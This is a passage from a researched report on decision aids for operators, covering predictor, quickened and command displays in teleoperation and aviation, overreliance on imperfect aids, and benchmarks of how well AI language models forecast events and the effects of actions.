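Common measures of picture quality can miss such errors. The video without the new objects omitted a possible collision, yet it scored higher on PSNR (25.7 decibels) than the corrected video (24.6). A measure that compares whole sequences favoured the corrected video. Khalil and Kwon's pixel error has the same weakness as PSNR, and they call it a coarse guide to how useful a prediction is.

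A predicted picture can also look natural but show things in the wrong place. One of the methods that Chakraborty and colleagues tested crops and enlarges the last picture. At the longer delays, it ranked second of five on a measure of how similar two pictures look, but last on PSNR.

Sharp pictures can also mislead. If the car ahead might either turn or go straight, a model trained to keep the average pixel error low will tend to blur the two possibilities together. Chakraborty and colleagues describe how newer models avoid this blur by adding randomness, so that each picture shows one possible future. The pictures are clearer, but the operator loses a visible sign that the outcome is uncertain.

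When a display draws an outline on the delayed picture, the operator can distinguish what the camera saw from what the computer predicted. A generated picture mixes the two, and designers often try to hide the boundary between them. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, compared two networks for filling holes in the picture and chose the one whose patches blended in more smoothly.

Designers could help operators tell real imagery from generated imagery. Chakraborty and colleagues' software has to identify the holes before filling them, so it could tint those areas on the operator's screen. A display could also show the delayed real picture beside the generated one. When each real frame arrived, the computer could compare it with the frame it had generated for that moment and warn the operator if they differed too much. The warning would still come one delay after the event that caused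 it.

### Showing the prediction or acting on it

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the vehicle's software detects the crossing car, then takes about 300 milliseconds to draw it into the operator's picture. If the vehicle braked by itself when it detected the car, it would not have to wait for the picture or the operator. The underwater vehicle in Hall's experiment similarly corrected for currents by itself.

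*Predictive Relative-Velocity Steering for Safe Robotic Manipulator Teleoperation in Dynamic Environments* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for a remote arm. The computer estimates an obstacle's speed from successive camera views and predicts where the obstacle will be a moment later, assuming the speed stays constant. It then redirects the operator's command to steer the arm around that position. The prediction involves no learning, and the whole calculation takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

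The researchers simulated 1,000 scenarios in which a ball flew towards the arm. When the camera data arrived 150 milliseconds late, the arm's tip avoided the ball in 80.1 per cent of runs with prediction and 73.5 per cent without it. With no delay, the figures were 82.7 and 78.8 per cent, so prediction helped more when the data were late. The simulations used a fixed, preplanned movement instead of an operator's commands. The researchers also had a person stack paper cups with a real arm, but only as a demonstration.

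*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) also combines a predictor display with automatic control. In its simulation, a vehicle drove between obstacles with a 500-millisecond delay. The display kept the vehicle on the path it would have taken without delay. Without the display, the vehicle left that path but hit nothing, because an automatic controller on board changed its course.

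The network in the 2022 paper instead predicts the path the operator intends to take, and the vehicle follows that path. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) adds the operator's eye movements to the forecast. In simulator trials with human drivers, this improved control and reduced mental effort at delays above 200 milliseconds. It also beat the version without eye movements at almost all delays. This is some of the best evidence that learned predictions help people, but the vehicle acted on the prediction itself, so the trials can't show whether generated video would help a person who steers by it.

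Trials with people are essential because a simulated operator may not behave like a real one. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) first tests its system with a simple controller in the operator's place, and notes that this leaves out human prediction, adaptation and reaction time. People then drove remotely over a real wireless network, with delays of about 100 milliseconds towards the vehicle and 300 back. This trial compared the system only with direct remote driving, so it can't show whether people do better with a neural network than with a conventional controller.

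An operator may notice that a display is wrong and hold back, but a machine that acts on a wrong prediction moves in a way the operator did not command. Even a correct action can confuse the operator. Hu and colleagues point out that some avoidance systems nearly stop the arm near an obstacle, and that an operator may mistake this for a broken connection and start sending abnormal commands. Their own system changes the arm's direction and keeps its speed relative to the obstacle the same. An arm that swerves for no visible reason could still puzzle an operator, and Hu and colleagues leave the effect on operators to future work.

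## When does a display inform the operator, and when does it decide for them?

An outline on a screen lets the operator decide how to steer a remote arm around an obstacle, but an arm that swerves automatically removes that choice. Many aids fall between these two, and they differ in how much of the decision the designer has made in advance. This difference matters most when the aid's calculation is wrong.

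Suppose a pilot has to climb to 10,000 feet and stay there. The aircraft is at 9,700 feet and climbing at 20 feet per second. The table lists five kinds of aid, starting with the one that leaves the most to the pilot.

| Kind of aid | What the pilot has | What the pilot still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Status display | Altitude 9,700 feet, climbing 20 feet per second | When to level off and how sharply |
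| Predictor display | A mark at 10,100 feet, where the aircraft will be in 20 seconds if nothing changes | The same, but without having to work out that the aircraft will overshoot |
| Quickened display | One error mark that already allows for the climb and now sits at zero | How to keep the mark at zero |
| Command display | A bar just below centre, meaning "lower the nose a little" | Whether to follow the bar |
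| Automatic action with a veto | An autopilot that levels off by itself, and a button to disconnect it | Whether and when to intervene |

Theunissen and Mulder, in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Studies into Manual Control Strategies with Perspective Flightpath Displays*, use a similar scale for landing displays. They class an arrow that shows where the aircraft is heading now as unprocessed status information, a symbol for its future position as processed status information, and a steering instruction as command information. On this scale a predictor is still a status display, because it describes the aircraft and the pilot still chooses what to do.

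### Quickening and the pilot as an amplifier

In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), H. P. Birmingham and F. V. Taylor of the US Naval Research Laboratory argue for giving people as little to work out as possible. They start from evidence that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simpler, at least for short periods. They conclude that a person and a machine perform best together if the person "need act only as a simple amplifier". That means the person only moves the stick in proportion to the error on the display.

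A pilot who acts only as an amplifier, moving the stick in proportion to the altitude error, can't hold an altitude with an ordinary display. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stick sets the aircraft's vertical acceleration and the target is 10,000 feet. A pilot who starts below the target keeps accelerating the aircraft upwards until it gets there, so it arrives climbing at its fastest and overshoots. The pilot then pushes it back down, and it swings above and below the target indefinitely, like a weight on a spring without friction.

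Good pilots avoid this by also watching the climb rate and easing off early, but this takes longer. McRuer and Krendel's instructor pilot took about three times as long to respond when he had to judge how fast the error was changing.

A quickened display does the extra work before showing the error:

shown error = true error + T × rate of change of the true error

The designer chooses T, in seconds. In the example, the true error is 300 feet and shrinks by 20 feet per second. With T at 15 seconds, the display shows an error of 300 − 15 × 20, or zero. If the pilot does nothing, the mark drifts past zero. Lowering the nose brings it back. The added term works like friction on the spring, so a pilot who responds only in proportion to the mark will settle at the right altitude.

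But the mark at zero doesn't show where the aircraft is. It would sit at zero if the aircraft were 600 feet low and climbing at 40 feet per second, 300 feet high and descending at 20, or exactly level at 10,000 feet. A pilot who could see only the mark could not tell these situations apart.

The designer's choice of T also determines how the aircraft approaches its altitude. If the pilot keeps the mark at zero, the climb rate always equals the altitude error divided by 15 seconds. Any pilot who does this will be 110 feet low after 15 seconds and 41 feet low after 30. A smaller T would bring the aircraft up faster but make it level off more sharply. A pilot who follows the mark is carrying out the designer's choice, perhaps without knowing that the designer made one.

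### A correct command can be too slow

A flight director, the standard command display in cockpits, combines errors in position and direction into one steering signal, which the pilot follows by keeping a bar centred. Theunissen and Mulder point out that pilots can't recover the separate errors from the combined signal. To know where they are, they have to scan several other instruments and combine the readings in their heads, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. The director's settings also limit how quickly a pilot can usefully respond to it.

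*Research in Predictive Instrumentation for Manual Control* (1963), a report by the American instrument maker Sperry Gyroscope Company for the US Navy and Army, notes a further problem with directors. A director shows the pilot which control movement is correct but not how long the manoeuvre will take, and the manoeuvre "may be correct, but it may take too long".

The altitude example shows how this can happen. Suppose another aircraft is about to cross, and the pilot has to be within 50 feet of 10,000 feet in 20 seconds. A director that uses the same sum as the quickened display, with T at 15 seconds, leaves the aircraft 79 feet low at that moment, even though the bar can stay centred the whole time.

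Sperry's engineers planned to compare six displays, from a plain position display to ones that combined prediction with a director. One would draw the paths the vehicle would take if the pilot centred the stick, held it where it was, or pushed it fully to either side. The full-stick paths would show the limits of what the vehicle can do. Another display would draw the path the vehicle would take if the pilot obeyed the director throughout, so the pilot could see at once whether it would arrive in time.

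The most elaborate design adds a control for changing the director's settings. The pilot adjusts them until the predicted path is good enough, and then follows the bar. In the altitude example, reducing T to 10 seconds would leave the aircraft about 41 feet low after 20 seconds, ignoring the moment it takes to steepen the climb. The machine still calculates each stick movement, but the pilot judges the predicted path against a purpose that isn't programmed into the machine.

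Sperry's report describes only the equipment and the planned experiments, so it has no results to show whether this appealing division of labour works. The engineers also expected the useful length of a prediction to depend on the time available. They suggested that an operator might want to see 3 seconds ahead in a 10-second problem and 9 seconds ahead in a 30-second one. A prediction shorter than the vehicle's response time would be useless, since the operator could not act in time to change what it showed.

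### A predictor can also narrow attention

Theunissen and Mulder tested a predictor on curved landing approaches. Their display draws a tunnel in perspective for the pilot to fly through, showing the intended path and how far the aircraft may stray from it. In the first experiment, five people, two of them student pilots and one not a pilot, each flew 30 approaches in a simulator. The tunnel was 22.5, 45 or 90 metres wide. Half the flights had an arrow showing the aircraft's present direction, and the other half a symbol showing its future position.

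People flew more accurately in narrower tunnels with both the arrow and the predictor. With the arrow they had to work harder, moving the controls more as the tunnel narrowed, while their control movements hardly changed with the predictor. About a fifth of the movements made with the arrow were larger than any made with the predictor.

Theunissen and Mulder draw a less welcome conclusion from the same result. If the width of the tunnel made no difference to how people moved the controls, they were probably steering by the predictor alone. The researchers expect the same of any added guidance symbol, whether a predictor or a flight director, because a pilot who wants to be accurate will use whatever shows the error most clearly.

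The pilots' instructions may have contributed to this. In the first experiment, the researchers asked pilots to fly as accurately as possible. In the second, five airline pilots each flew 30 approaches through a tunnel 135 metres wide and were asked only to stay inside it with as little effort as possible. These pilots often left an error uncorrected for a while, and neither their distance from the centre nor their direction explained when they corrected it. Theunissen and Mulder think the pilots judged how long they had before they would hit a wall. A calculation of this time matched the direction of their corrections when it allowed for the aircraft's turn, but one that assumed a straight path did not match them in the curves.

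A display of the path and its limits therefore lets pilots decide when an error matters. A flight director removes that decision, because its bar moves for every error. A predictor falls in between, because it doesn't prescribe an action, but pilots trying to be accurate may treat it as a target and do little else.

### Forecasting another aircraft

Another pilot's aircraft is harder to predict than one's own. In the 1990s, American aviation authorities were considering free flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart from other traffic, with controllers stepping in only when necessary. Pilots would need a traffic display, and *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997) tested how much prediction it should contain.

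Their pilots were flight instructors. The abstract reports eighteen of them and the method section fifteen, which matches the statistics. Each flew 60 short encounters in a desktop simulator, and in nine out of ten another aircraft was going to come too close, meaning within 3 miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically. Pilots could turn, climb, descend or change speed. They also had to watch for faint lights at the top of the screen, a task that stood in for looking out of the window.

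The simplest display showed both aircraft and a line predicting the path of the pilot's own aircraft over the next 45 seconds. Another display also showed the intruder's predicted path. The fullest display added a threat vector, a line that pointed to where the intruder would be at its closest and moved nearer to the pilot's own aircraft as that moment approached. If the vector touched the intruder's predicted path, both aircraft symbols lit up.

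Each addition reduced the number of predicted conflicts. Actual conflicts also fell, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.09). Pilots found the task less mentally demanding with more prediction, whereas in some earlier studies predictive displays improved tracking but raised workload. The extra lines did not free the pilots to look elsewhere. With every display, they took about four seconds to notice the lights and missed about three in ten.

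The threat vector may also have changed what the pilots chose to do. With the vector they turned more and flew somewhat longer paths than with the two predicted lines alone, though most of this evidence was again marginal. The vector contained no instruction to turn, but it showed the danger on a map seen from above, which may have made a sideways escape easier to see. If so, a forecast can influence a decision without recommending anything, by making one option more visible than the others.

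The experiment also did not test how well pilots judged the threat vector's forecast. The intruder never changed its speed, heading or planned altitude, so the lines were as accurate as a straight-line prediction can be. In real traffic, pilots do turn, sometimes because they have seen the other aircraft.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) gave pilots a predictor that was sometimes wrong. They treat trust as a question of attention, so a pilot who trusts the predictor attends to it, while one who doubts it attends more to the aircraft's actual position. Wrong predictions made pilots perform somewhat worse, especially when the predictor showed a complicated conflict. The researchers infer that pilots were giving the predictor much of their attention.

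But the pilots knew how unreliable the predictor was, and they appeared to divide their attention fairly well given that. They could also see both aircraft on the same screen as the forecast, so they could check the forecast against the aircraft without relying on memory.

A study of ice on aircraft found much greater harm. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots often can't see it, particularly on the tailplane, the small wing at the back. Its location matters because pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls.

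*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that all were commercial pilots and that each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

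Pilots without an aid stalled in 30 per cent of cases. With an aid, they stalled in 18 per cent of cases when it was right and 89 per cent when it was wrong. The simulator also reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that ice can cause, but this independent evidence was evidently seldom enough to prevent a stall when the aid was wrong.

These percentages, which do not separate the status and command displays, allow a rough estimate of how reliable the aid would have to be. If it is right a fraction r of the time, then:

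average stall rate = r × 18.1 + (1 − r) × 88.9

At 70 per cent reliability, the stall rate with the aid averages 39 per cent, so these pilots would have stalled less often without it. A wrong message raised the stall rate about five times as much as a right one lowered it. The aid would reduce stalls only above about 83 per cent reliability, and at 95 per cent it would bring the stall rate down to 22 per cent.

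The estimate assumes that pilots would treat a better aid the same way. They would probably check it less because it would rarely be wrong, so they might be even less prepared for its few errors. The groups were also small and made up of different pilots, so differences between the pilots could explain part of the gap.

Sarter and Schroeder found that accurate information helped with either display, and that wrong information hurt performance especially with the command display and with kinds of icing the pilots did not know well. A plausible reason is that a pilot who reads "pull back" can act without working out what the ice would do, whereas a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" has to think about its effects and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving that way.

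Overreliance means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, or when operators should have judged for themselves. Status displays seem to cause less of it, but they did not prevent it. With both displays, pilots who received wrong information performed worse than unaided pilots.

Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in dangerous settings unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, whose project included the study, are more willing to use commands. They argue that a pilot in a developing stall may have no time to turn a diagnosis into an action, and that an immediate response may be worth the risk that it is sometimes wrong. If there is time to think, or if a wrong action would be disastrous, the status display is safer. Both positions fit the data, since a pilot with two seconds left can't exercise much judgment with any display.

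None of these studies directly compares predictive displays with command displays. Sarter and Schroeder's status display showed the ice's current location, and the traffic experiments had no command display. Predictive displays, like status displays, leave the pilot to choose an action, which seems to be what mattered. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though not established, that the results for status displays extend to predictive ones.

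Pilots can also rely on an aid too little. Bragg and colleagues warn that experience with a system, or a dislike of new technology, can lead pilots to ignore it when they should use it.

### The decision inside an alarm

An alert gives operators information, but it also contains a decision about when to warn them. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, describe how people's performance with an alerting system depends on how reliably it separates real dangers from harmless situations and on its threshold, the point at which it sounds.

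Suppose an alarm sounds when the predicted altitude 20 seconds ahead is more than 200 feet off. Lowering the threshold to 100 feet produces earlier warnings but more false ones. Raising it to 300 feet reduces false alarms, but the pilot learns of some real problems later or not at all. The prediction is equally good in each case. Because the pilot hears only the alarm, whoever sets the threshold has decided for them how many false alarms an earlier warning is worth.

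A predictor with no alarm lets the pilot make that trade-off each time, but only if the pilot is looking. An alarm, by contrast, can draw attention to a problem nobody was watching for. Bragg and colleagues' icing display has a strip across the pilot's forward view for this purpose, and they also tested vibration on the skin, because pilots' eyes are already busy.

### What a veto is worth

When an autopilot is flying, the pilot needs to act only if something goes wrong, but must first notice that it has. In 1972, the crew of an airliner approaching Miami set the autopilot to hold their altitude while they investigated a faulty landing-gear light. The altitude hold disengaged. The crew could have taken over at any moment, but nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people.

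An autopilot can also hide a problem while working as designed. Bragg and colleagues calculated how a small airliner, the Twin Otter, responds as ice builds up in level flight. Over five minutes at constant power, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air rose by 1.2 degrees in straight flight and 1.6 degrees in a holding turn, while the speed fell. The altimeter would have given no sign of this. In related simulations, severe ice could lead to a stall with the altitude-hold autopilot engaged, especially at low speed, because the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold altitude.

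A pilot in this position has a veto but little reason to use it, so the pilot's control is nominal. The signs of icing are a loss of speed, a need for more power and odd trim adjustments by the autopilot. When Bragg's colleagues surveyed airline pilots, only a few mentioned such signs, and 93 per cent said they mainly looked for ice by eye. Only 386 of 6,407 pilots replied, so the share may be different for pilots in general.

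The same problem arises on ships, and in the 1970s US Navy inventors proposed to solve it by moving one step back along the scale. *Combination pursuit and compensatory display system* (Dimmick, Weingartner and colleagues, 1978) describes a conventional ship, where the helmsman either lets the autopilot steer or turns it off and steers without it. Near another ship, helmsmen had to turn it off because a brief malfunction could cause a collision before anyone noticed, so they lost its calculations when they needed them most.

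In the inventors' additional mode, the computer calculates the same rudder angle as before but sends it to a dial. One pointer shows the computed angle and another shows the angle the helmsman has set. Three lights show whether to turn the wheel to port, to starboard or not at all. The inventors think judging whether an angle is reasonable is a suitable job for a person.

The change matters most when the helmsman is inattentive. An autopilot's mistake turns the ship unless somebody stops it, whereas a wrong dial has no effect until somebody turns the wheel, which gives the helmsman a chance to object. But the inventors also wanted to make the task as simple as possible, and these two aims conflict. A helmsman can match two pointers perfectly without looking at the other ship, and the tunnel experiments suggest that people given a sharp target to follow tend to concentrate on it.

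Designers can also give the veto to the machine. Bragg and colleagues propose a system that estimates how much ice has weakened the aircraft and then limits what the pilot can do, such as how steeply the aircraft may bank. The limits could be soft, so that the pilot can push past them, or hard. With a hard limit the system overrules the pilot, so its estimate has to be accurate. In simulations, the neural network that makes the estimate was off by more than 1 per cent of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft only 0.31 per cent of the time. Bragg and colleagues credit this mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in a real aircraft. They also found that long waves in the atmosphere can reduce an aircraft's performance much as ice does.

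### Uncertainty and practice

Pilots who know how reliable an aid is can divide their attention accordingly, as they did in the traffic experiment with faulty predictions. Bragg and colleagues' icing display therefore continuously updates pilots on how reliable the system is. In 2002, their list of future work still included helping pilots trust the system the right amount.

A predictor can also show how uncertain its prediction is. If the climb rate in the altitude example is uncertain by 3 feet per second, the position in 20 seconds is uncertain by 60 feet, and the display can draw a bar from 10,040 to 10,160 feet instead of a single mark. The pilot sees that the aircraft will overshoot, but not exactly by how much. If the bar ran from 9,950 to 10,250 feet, the pilot would see that overshooting was only likely and might wait a few seconds for a better estimate.

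Designers can also attach a confidence figure to a command, but "lower the nose, 70 per cent sure" is harder to use. It doesn't show what would happen if the command were wrong, or whether waiting would be safe. A pilot would need the underlying forecast to judge that.

Loss of skill is another reason to be cautious about aids that take over more of the decision. A pilot who always follows a quickened mark gets no practice at reading a climb rate, and one who always follows a director gets little practice at choosing a manoeuvre. A pilot with a predictor still practises choosing, but not working out where the aircraft is heading, and so could also struggle if the predictor failed. Birmingham and Taylor limited their case for simple tasks to short periods of activity, and short experiments can't show what is lost over longer periods. Wickens and Morphew's pilots spent about three hours with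 their displays. Measuring the loss would require pilots who had flown with an aid for months to hold an altitude or avoid an intruder without it.

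## How well can AI forecast the consequences of an action?

The operator of a remote rover can steer with a predictor display because its outline shows where a command would take the rover, and the returning picture soon shows whether that prediction was right. The operator can also easily tell a good outcome (passing through the gate) from a bad one (hitting the rock beside it).

A forecast of the effects of a trade, a law or a software agent's next step needs the same three properties before a person can use it to control the outcome. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can generate an answer to almost any question about the future. But researchers have mostly tested their forecasts on events that the person asking doesn't control.

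### Forecasting events

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

ForecastBench uses this measure to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the market questions, come from prediction platforms, where crowds bet on events or estimate their chances. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the July 2026 results. Several systems were statistically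 indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above them on the market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute also says that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

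A more basic difficulty is that forecasters can see the crowd's price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post based on public data, Dominus (2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying that price. The scores below use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
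|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models' forecasts added almost no information to the market price, and copying the price would have been more accurate. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The test models lacked the search tools that the best systems have, so those systems may depend less on the price. But someone deciding whether to take an action seldom has a market price for its consequences.

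AI systems have also caught up on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots were significantly behind the platform's professional forecasters in three of the four quarters to June 2025. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still ranked the professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*), and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

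The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a newsletter article whose writer works with one of the competing companies, compares such wins to exhibition matches. Still, the best systems now perform near the level of the best people on several different tests.

These tests cover a narrower range of forecasts than a person in control needs. The cup's questions, all to be settled within four months, included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions settled by April 2026 were mostly those with the shortest horizons. Almost none of the questions depend on what the forecaster's client might do.

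### What follows an action and what the action causes

A conditional forecast predicts what will follow if someone takes a given action. It can be accurate and still mislead someone deciding whether to act, because people often act for reasons that also affect the outcome.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a member of the forecasting company FutureSearch asked a language model, Claude Opus 5, how likely an AI disaster costing over a billion dollars would be if the United States passed a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI, and how likely if it didn't. The model's estimates were 62 per cent with the law and 8 per cent without it. It gave the law a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, and its explanation for the higher figure was that only a severe shock could push the law through so quickly, not that the law would cause disasters.

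An example with invented numbers, which give almost the same answers, shows how this works. Suppose a shock has a 2 per cent chance of happening.

| | After a shock | Without a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a disaster if it passes | 75% | 5% |
| Chance of a disaster if it doesn't | 90% | 7% |

The law makes a disaster less likely whether or not there has been a shock. But it passes in only about 1.5 per cent of cases, and four fifths of those follow a shock. When the law passes, the chance of a disaster is therefore 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 5, or 61 per cent. When it doesn't pass, there has almost never been a shock, so the chance is about 8 per cent.

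To find the law's effect, we have to hold the chance of a shock at 2 per cent whether or not the law passes. The chance of a disaster is then 0.02 × 75 + 0.98 × 5, or 6.4 per cent, with the law and 8.7 per cent without it. Someone who read the conditional forecasts as effects would think the law made a disaster eight times as likely, when it cuts the risk by about a quarter.

The rover's predictor avoids this problem because the motors respond to a command the same way whatever the operator's reason for giving it. A model trained on recorded driving may have the problem, because drivers often brake hard just before a collision and the model could learn that braking leads to collisions.

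FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by telling its forecaster to imagine being in the room advising the decision maker, and to forecast each option separately. The company says this works only if one particular person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grants fit these conditions fairly well, but steering doesn't, because an operator can reverse most actions a moment later. The company has a track record for its ordinary forecasts but gives no accuracy test of the causal ones, and it says it did not fix the example of the law.

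Another remedy is to forecast every combination of the decision and its background conditions, then combine the forecasts as in the calculation above. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to forecast but take an AI little compute. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that at least one company does something like this but that nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out the condition that matters, which here is the shock. The institute found about a year earlier that AIs did significantly worse on ordinary conditional questions than on unconditional ones. Its staff expected gradual improvement.

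### Worlds that can run twice

Researchers can use a computer game to see what happens both with and without an action, which they can't do when a country passes a law. Two groups have done this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. They save a game, change one thing, and let both versions continue.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) tried two changes to a game, giving a civilisation 500 gold and switching its government to a republic. Each of nine language models forecast the changed game better when it was told about the change, though the researchers call these runs demonstrations. Forecast error on quantities such as cities and gold was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

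Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test, with 475 game worlds, eleven kinds of change and eleven language models. They measured how well a model predicts the size of an effect with a score they call capture:

capture = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects)

Capture is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that always predicts no effect. If a change adds 10 cities and the model predicts 25, the error is 15 and the capture is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. The table compares four of the strongest models. In the first column, a score of 0 means the model did no better than extending the trend. In the second, it means no better than predicting no effect, and in the third, no better than guessing.

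| Forecaster | Future quantities | Size of effects (capture) | Direction of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

All four models forecast the game better than a trend line, but their predictions of the size of the effects were less accurate than a prediction of no change. They tended to get the direction right. Even then, 17 to 35 per cent of their predictions, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect.

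The models overreacted. The researchers also described placebo changes, which had a negligible effect on the game, and the models shifted their forecasts about as much for these as for real changes. This is a serious fault in forecasting the consequences of an action, because an operator would see large consequences from actions that do almost nothing, as if the outline on a predictor display jumped whenever the operator touched the stick.

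Ordinary knowledge of the system may help improve the forecasts. The manual in the table explained the game's rules and the regularities from 447 other worlds, and with it and some tools, GPT-5.6 Sol went from −0.60 to a positive score. The two closed models, Opus and Sol, ran on only a tenth of the questions and at medium effort, so they might do better at full effort.

Li and colleagues also had models advise an AI player. Advice from Opus and Sol improved the player's plans by 1.3 to 1.4 points more than having the player reconsider them on its own, while advice from Kimi K3 made them 0.7 points worse. Kimi K3 was the best of the three at forecasting quantities and the worst at judging hidden conditions in the game. A good record on event forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model can advise on actions. This comparison covered only 36 worlds.

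### Forecasting real experiments

A randomised trial assigns a treatment by chance, so earlier events don't determine who receives it. The average difference in outcomes between the treated and untreated groups therefore measures the treatment's effect. This makes trials the best real-world test of causal forecasts.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and each was tested only on papers that first appeared after its training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials.

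The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about half a point on an exam where pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

The forecasts look less accurate when we take the square roots of these figures, which give a typical effect of about 0.20 standard deviations and a typical error of about 0.15, or roughly three quarters of the effect. A few papers with large errors account for much of this error, which is why the median is so much smaller. Some of the error also comes from the studies themselves, because a trial with a limited number of people measures its effect imprecisely. When Vivalt removes that part for the papers that allow it, the typical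 error falls to about three fifths of the typical effect. Forecasts this accurate could help someone choose between programmes, but they would often be wrong about which of two similar ones works better.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. The models gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. Errors were larger where the ranges were wider, so an operator could use a wide range as a warning to go slowly.

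Three differences may explain why models beat the "no effect" answer here but lost to it in Freeciv. The scores differ, since capture counts every error in proportion to its size while squared error mostly reflects the large ones. Trials average over many people, whereas a single changed game can drift from its unchanged twin by chance. Economists also usually test ideas that already have a literature, which the models have read.

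How the questions were selected probably helped too. Vivalt kept only studies with detailed plans, and her screening removed about half of the candidate questions, mainly because the published result didn't match the question closely enough. Forecasts also tended to be better when plans were longer. A person overseeing a fast process seldom has a careful written description of each action and its setting.

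In an earlier study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each version of a survey experiment as many individual Americans would. Across 469 effects, its predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they overestimated effect sizes, much as the models did in Freeciv. Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

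*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings in economics and social science and found that they fail systematically on the counter-intuitive ones. These may be the most worrying errors, because forecasts are most useful when a policy doesn't work as people expect. In those cases, a model that shares the common intuition will confirm the mistake of the person it advises.

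### How soon does anyone find out?

An operator can check a rover's predicted outline almost immediately, but most AI forecasts take weeks or months to check, and forecasts for untried options can't be checked at all. Scores on past questions can substitute for immediate feedback only if the new question resembles the old ones. The Freeciv results show that a good record at extending trends can be a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the effects of an intervention.

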